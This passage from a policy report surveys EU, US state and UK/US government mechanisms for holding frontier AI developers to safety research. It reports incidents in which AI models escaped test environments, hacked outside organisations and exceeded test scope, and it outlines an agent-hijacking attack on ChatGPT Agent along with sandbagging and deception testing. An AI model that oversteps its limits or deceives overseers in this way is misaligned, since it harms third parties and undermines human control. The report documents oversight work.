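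The company records all this in a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report by then and the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model.

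After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. If the model is among its most capable and has changed, the company must update the report at least every six months. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. These provisions could help outside researchers produce the next improvement in testing.

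The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

### Who decides what is state of the art

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code provides a way to settle competing claims about which method is best. For example, two research groups might each claim to have the best available test for deception, and a provider might claim that its own unpublished test is better than both. The Act and the Code also leave open how to determine which methods qualify as state of the art and when new evidence should raise regulators' expectations.

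Their memo is a joint project of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a non-profit. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. The Future Society (2026), in a summary under the same title, gives the central argument that if the state of the art goes beyond what providers accept, their acceptance can't establish it. The wider community of experts has to establish it, through means such as peer review and independent reproduction of results. Anyone, including a provider, can advance the state of the art if the claim survives that scrutiny.

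The memo proposes three criteria. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as a university group's new test for sandbagging:

- *Availability*: providers must be able to use the method. A test that works only on tiny models built for research would fail. The group wouldn't necessarily have to publish every detail, since a model's developers could train it to beat a fully public test.
- *Proportionality*: the method must offer the best balance between effectiveness and burden. When a risk is high or uncertain, a more demanding method is justified even if it costs more.
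- *Verifiability*: outsiders must be able to check the claim. The group would have to document its method, and others would have to get the same results. A provider's assurance that its private test works better would not be enough.

The proposed process has three steps. Someone first monitors current practice for gaps, which can appear when, for example, models begin to recognise a common type of test. Researchers, companies or anyone else then develop methods to fill the gap and send their evidence to the AI Office. Finally the Office, with help from a panel of scientists where necessary, decides whether a method meets the criteria and announces the new standard.

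To make this work, the memo recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge effectiveness and open a secure channel for evidence. The Office should also formalise the scientists' role in disputed cases, collect regular advice from safety institutes and evaluators, and keep a register of state-of-the-art methods, according to the memo. The Office already chairs a Signatory Taskforce, through which it can tell providers what it expects of them. A register would give the same information to researchers outside the Taskforce, so they could see which methods they had to improve on.

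The memo's reading fits the Code's wording better than one in which providers decide, because letting providers decide would make the two standards the same. It also favours the universities and non-profits that produced the memo, which would gain a formal say in what companies must do. The proposal does not bind the AI Office. Without a register or some equivalent, a developer has no reliable way of knowing which of thousands of papers have changed its duties.

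Critics can object that such vague duties leave the choice with the provider. The provider selects the tests, sets its own risk tiers and describes both as state of the art. If two methods are defensible, it will probably use the cheaper one. The words "appropriate" and "adequate" give it even more discretion. On this view, the Code requires developers to justify in writing what they already wanted to do.

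The provider chooses its methods first, but the AI Office can overrule that choice. Signatories must record why they relied on a particular method and give the Office that record when it asks. Vague wording is therefore a risk for the provider too, since it can't defend itself by showing that it ran every test on a list. A precise list would also become outdated. A law that named Anthropic's quick biology tests, for example, would have kept requiring them after they stopped being informative.

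This reply depends on the regulator being able to tell a weak method from a strong one and being willing to tell a large company that its method is weak. If the AI Office never enforces the state-of-the-art duty, then *p*, the chance of a fine in the deterrence formula, is zero.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so providers could not be fined in the first year. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide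 annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, so a researcher's finding could start an official inquiry without the developer's agreement.

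The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date must be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week.

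The Commission sent one set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. It sent the other, about safety and security, to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name these developers, but she told Euractiv that the Commission had asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. A developer that ignores outside research now has to tell a regulator how it handles such advice, which puts some pressure on it even if no penalty follows.

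The requests were a mild first step. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found them less simple than the title suggests. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request, and can be fined if it doesn't answer that one either. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

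The AI Office faced a harder case over the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment, whereas Claude had real internet access because an outside testing partner had misconfigured its environment.

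Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, the Office had judged the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since. The Commission received their replies on 24 November.

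In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had imposed no penalty in the case and had not yet issued a formal decision on what "state of the art" requires.

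*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from October that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Six types of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would make it hard for a company to escape a fine by stalling, but it also suggests that the Commission expects slow cases. Political pressure could also weaken the Commission's resolve. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal proceedings could raise tensions further.

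Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, since it exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act. In its first recital, signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and the Code can't extend what the Act covers. If the narrow reading prevails, developers will face the least risk of enforcement by the AI Office while they test models that nobody outside the company has seen.

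## American laws that enforce published promises and require audits

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and penalize them for breaking it. Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor every year. None of these states requires state-of-the-art methods, so a developer can usually ignore a new research result unless its own framework commits it to act on such results. Federal proposals would go further and let the government test a model or stop it.

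### From the California report to SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models, in 2024. A working group of experts then wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for him and published the final version in June 2025. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

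The report clearly reached the lawmakers, because the act cites it, which is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between the two. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". It also cites the report and hearing testimony on advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the act adopts key elements of the report.

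The report's influence on the bill is harder to establish. The bill dates from January 2025, before the final report. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the duty to publish safety frameworks was added in Assembly amendments dated 5 September, after the report came out. But the same analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. SB 1047 also shows that lawmakers wanted stricter rules before the report existed. The report may have affected which rules the governor would sign more than whether anyone proposed them.

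The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks, but added that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's lawmakers made nearly the same finding. For a company that already publishes a full framework, the main effect of these laws is to require it to continue.

### What developers must publish

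SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later training on the same model. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for reporting very large models. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

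A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include:

- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including a model that gets round human oversight

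The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card, the technical report that developers usually publish with a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so outside researchers can't expect to see them.

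Some of the act's definitions cover problems that alignment researchers study. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This includes the risk that a model does so by evading its developer's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts as such an incident if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so researchers who build a model organism to study deception don't have to report each time it deceives them in such a test.

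The other types of incident all involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, so a model that escapes a test environment, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, would not automatically count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now much the same as California's law. The governor signed the original in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs in some ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and developers must register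 with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

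### How research gets into a framework

All three laws list the topics a framework must cover and let the developer decide what to write about each. If a company's framework commits it to testing each new model on hacking exercises chosen by its security team, the company complies by running those exercises. If university researchers then show that the exercises miss a dangerous skill, the company has no clear duty to replace them unless its framework made a promise that requires it, such as to use the best published test.

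The framework must cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". As with best practice in the EU's Code, a method qualifies under that last phrase once the industry accepts it. The Code also requires developers to keep up with the forefront of research, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

Research has a more direct use under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The law prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. If a company claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and independent researchers then publish strong evidence that it can, repeating the claim will be harder to defend as reasonable. The ban gives developers a reason to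 read outside research, though a cautious developer could instead make fewer or weaker claims.

Officials can also update some of the rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must review the evidence, including scientific literature, and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions affect who has to comply, but the legislature would still need to act on the advice. New York's office has more power, since it can write rules and consider requiring extra information from developers. A researcher with a better way of reporting test results could ask the office to adopt it without waiting for a new statute.

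The penalties for breaking a framework's promises are small. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets California's maximum at $1 million per violation and lets only the state's Attorney General sue for it. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 13 minutes. If the developer could save $100 million by skipping a safeguard that its framework promises, New York's Attorney General would have to prove 34 separate violations before the penalties matched the saving, even if she were certain to catch it. Fines this small will mostly influence companies that already want to avoid the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

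### Two studies of what the frameworks promise

These laws enforce whatever a framework commits its developer to, so their effect depends heavily on how specific the commitments are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

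Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was in measures that at least one competitor had already promised to take.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
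| Risk treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most in governance by copying existing practices, possibly because they can borrow from older industries. In risk analysis, even the best existing practices scored poorly, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed may not exist yet. New research could therefore make the most difference in risk analysis.

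None of the twelve companies scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no method for measuring severity. On the risk of losing control of a model, companies usually described open research directions instead of safeguards. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

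The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Other high-risk industries developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, and three of the six researchers had helped devise the benchmark. The researchers scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also graded Anthropic before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The vague wording is still a problem, because an attorney general has to enforce what the company wrote, and a company can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing. The laws may even encourage such language, since a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by making its commitments less definite.

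Companies can also change a specific commitment later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many such changes an outsider could learn about from a company's own explanation of a revision. He collected every public version he could find of the same twelve companies' frameworks, then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act, or whether the company "must" or "may" do something.

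Eight of those revisions came with a changelog or announcement. Together, the eight contained 392 material changes. The companies fully identified 140 of them. For another 134, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 118. The share of silent changes was therefore 30% on the lenient measure and 64% on the strict one, which also counts partly announced changes as silent.

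Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve revisions weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. OpenAI's next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog didn't mention the change. This made it harder for outside researchers to hold OpenAI accountable for giving them access.

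The exact percentages are uncertain. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes. The models were versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The checkers agreed well on which changes were material but often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The strict rate falls from 64% to 49% when counting whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments. The figures also leave out five Anthropic revisions that the company published with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. The finding that weakening was more common than strengthening is more certain, since it held when Zhu left out any single company.

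SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. The act requires a developer to follow its current framework but allows it to write a weaker one as long as it publishes a justification. Anthropic explained its main reasons at length, but its account left out 27 of the 86 material changes Zhu found in the revision that dropped the pledge, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework whose wording closely follows the California act, so it isn't clear that the state could ever have enforced the pledge.

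Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which a redline would satisfy. This would take a developer little work, because it already has both versions of the text. It would not stop a company from weakening a promise, but regulators, journalists and researchers would find out sooner. The existing duty to justify changes has so far had no visible effect on how often developers stay silent about them. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed after, though eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

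### What an outside auditor measures against

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act follows the same basic template as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider its annual independent audit requirement a significant step beyond those laws. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

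Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require on-site reading and restrict note-taking.

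The senate's text of Illinois SB 315 requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) predicts that AI audits will involve verifying whether safeguards work, which is more than this text requires. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these cover how to conduct an audit, not how safe a model should be or which test for deception is good enough.

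For most technical questions, the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a particular sandbagging test before every release. The auditor could find from the records that the developer skipped the test for one model out of four, and report a deviation. If the developer had run the test every time, the auditor could find it compliant even though researchers had since shown that models easily defeat the test. The auditor's recommendations need only cover how to comply better. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current framework will also miss any commitment the developer has quietly removed.

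An auditor can look further in one way, because the section of the law that it checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer tells the public that its tests rule out sandbagging, an auditor who knows of contrary research would have good reason to ask whether the statement is misleading, though it might prefer not to if it wants the developer to hire it again the next year.

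Even a narrow audit improves on the other two states' laws. California's Attorney General could tell from public documents that a developer had not published a framework, but would struggle to find out that its engineers had skipped a promised test. In the deterrence formula, the audit raises *p*, the chance that a breach leads to a fine, while *F* stays small. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so researchers will be able to criticise a superficial audit. Cooley warns developers that the findings could also become evidence in lawsuits, which may worry them more than the penalty.

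California addressed who should do such checks in two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. SB 813 began as a more ambitious plan to license private bodies that would set safety standards and certify developers against them. The plan also gave certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. Lawmakers amended both bills before passing them.

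Under the original idea behind SB 813, private bodies would have checked developers against standards the bodies wrote themselves, rather than against the developers' own promises. A body could have required a newly published test before any developer promised to use it. But it would also have had a reason not to add requirements, because developers could choose the least demanding body. The state would have had to refuse licences to bodies with weak standards, and officials would have needed enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak standard.

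### Powers to test or stop a model

Under disclosure and audit laws, developers still decide whether to release their models. Federal proposals under discussion in December 2026 would let the government test models or stop them. They include the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and a draft bill from Anthropic.

A government that runs its own tests can use a research group's method whether or not any developer likes it. If the government can also stop a model's release, the results matter more, because a bad one could block a launch instead of leading to a $1 million penalty. But test results can be inconclusive, as those of Anthropic's early biology tests were. Who has the burden of proof could therefore matter as much as the quality of the tests. Inconclusive results would keep a model off the market if the developer had to prove it safe, but would let it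 through if the government had to prove it dangerous.

New York's original RAISE Act came closer to this approach than any state law now does. PYMNTS reported that it prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could then have relied on a university's findings about a model even if the developer's framework set no relevant threshold. The original also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their safety assessments. These provisions would have given outside research far more weight than anything in the final act, but the March 2026 amendments removed them before the law took effect.

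The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has no legal force, so no attorney general can use it to fine a signatory that breaks its commitments. California could still penalise a signatory that copied those commitments into its published framework and then failed to keep them. But the signatory could leave them out of the framework, or remove them later with a justification.

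Supporters and opponents of federal legislation also disagree about whether it should override state laws. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while the country lacks a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. A single national law would spare developers several sets of rules, but the states have already reduced that burden by copying one another's laws.

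California and New York can let a developer meet state incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. The Illinois senate's version extends this option to the whole act, but only if the federal rule requires comparable independent audits. Congress could still override state laws without requiring audits, and doing so before 2028 would cancel the Illinois audits before the first one began.

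## Government institutes and independent evaluators

Government testers in Britain and the United States examine some frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers. Neither country has a law that makes developers cooperate, so a developer can withhold its model from testing. The testers' findings have led a developer to repair a serious flaw within a day.

### The two institutes and their legal position

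The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that Britain created a body to monitor the risks of frontier AI but, unlike the EU, did not regulate its development. AISI's staff test models for dangerous capabilities, try to defeat their safeguards, and write software that other testers use, but they don't approve releases. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the institute stressed early on that it would not label any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

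The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its main work, evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed much the same.

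OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American institute, CAISI, since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it a version with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a question about weapons may still be able to answer it.

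Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. CAISI's position is weaker still, because it has no permanent legal standing and Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. Politics within the government can also disrupt CAISI's work. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

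### When a developer withholds a model

A developer that refuses to be tested breaks no law in either country. In May 2024 a committee of British MPs asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, Wired-Gov reported. Being named would have embarrassed a company but carried no other penalty.

AISI's weak position became obvious in September 2026. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald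 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, though its only explanation was that no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had not lost all access to frontier models. De Zoete noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

British ministers had nothing to enforce, so they negotiated for access. In a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described weeks of talks with the US government and the laboratories. Access returned 17 days after the Politico report. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and he warned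 against assuming that any such arrangement was permanent.

Laboratories decide which outsiders may test their models, but the episode shows that the White House can also interrupt the testing. It apparently did so with a request.

### One evaluation from agreement to publication

In the best-documented case, both institutes tested OpenAI's safeguards in the summer of 2025. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

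Under its voluntary agreement, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user, which let CAISI's team learn how the system was built before they attacked the released version. AISI, which was testing safeguards against biological misuse, got more extensive access. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let AISI read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous conversations, and switched off particular protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

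CAISI tested whether an attacker could take over the agent. It combined ordinary computer security with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests.

CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let someone control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

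CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI's work took longer and went in rounds. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. The two met about once a week from May until after the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

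OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short notice published on 25 September, credits the institutes' work with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. OpenAI and the government agree that the tests led to changes, but nearly everything the public knows about those changes comes from the company that made them. Even AISI's judgement that the safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's post.

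OpenAI would surely have fixed the hole that let strangers impersonate its customers if it had known about it, but it did not. On the biological side, OpenAI's other testing campaigns ran to more than 5,000 hours, and AISI still reported over a dozen problems. Some of them mattered less than the count suggests, because AISI, unlike a criminal, could read the monitors' reasoning and did not have to worry about OpenAI banning its accounts.

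OpenAI's private benefit from the safeguard, *b* in the deterrence formula, was already larger than the safeguard's cost, so it acted without any threat of a fine once the institutes supplied the missing information. The case provides little evidence of how a developer would respond to a finding that was expensive to act on, such as the discovery that its next flagship model deceives users and needs months of retraining.

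### Results that changed conduct and results that informed the public

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite its parent department's annual report. It is harder to learn how many were fixed. In 2024 MPs asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found, and whether it had asked the developer for changes. Publishing those three facts for every test would let outsiders see how often a finding alters a model. NIST's total of 40 evaluations doesn't show this either, because it includes tests that changed nothing.

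A more recent AISI result led OpenAI to promise changes in its conduct. On 25 July 2026 the institute began a routine cyber evaluation in which models worked inside controlled copies of real-world networks. On 3 August it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI disclosed this and said it would establish clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents, and bring together national institutes, evaluators and other laboratories to improve how they run high-risk tests. AISI had set out to measure what the models could do and incidentally learned something about whether they stay within limits, which is closer to the concerns of alignment research. The changes OpenAI described concern how tests are run, though, and would leave the models' tendencies as they were.

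Other results mainly inform officials and the public. AISI's trends report of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. This is useful evidence that safeguards can improve, but it also implies that a determined expert could still bypass them. The report made no requests of any particular developer, so its figures have an effect only if someone else uses them, for instance if a regulator asks a company why its safeguards fail in ten minutes when a competitor's last for hours.

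### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second American route for testing models, run largely by security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The other is a voluntary framework with three parts:

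- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government can together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure that need time to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, not directly before a public launch. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order would give the NSA no power to delay the release if its tests went badly. The American AI Security Act, one of the bills before Congress, would make such a review compulsory.

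Lawyers and lobbyists still took the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but sets up substantial machinery, and calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. This last claim overlooks CAISI, which had already been doing such tests for the same administration. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, quotes a view that fears remain that the voluntary system could later become mandatory. A government that already has trained testers, secure computers and a working threshold would find it easier to make the tests compulsory than one starting from nothing.

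The order offers outside researchers little. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A university group that invents a better test of hacking skill can send it to the NSA but may never learn whether the agency uses it. The group also can't show that the existing test is flawed, because that test is classified. Since the threshold concerns cyber capability, the process would not cover a model that constantly deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking.

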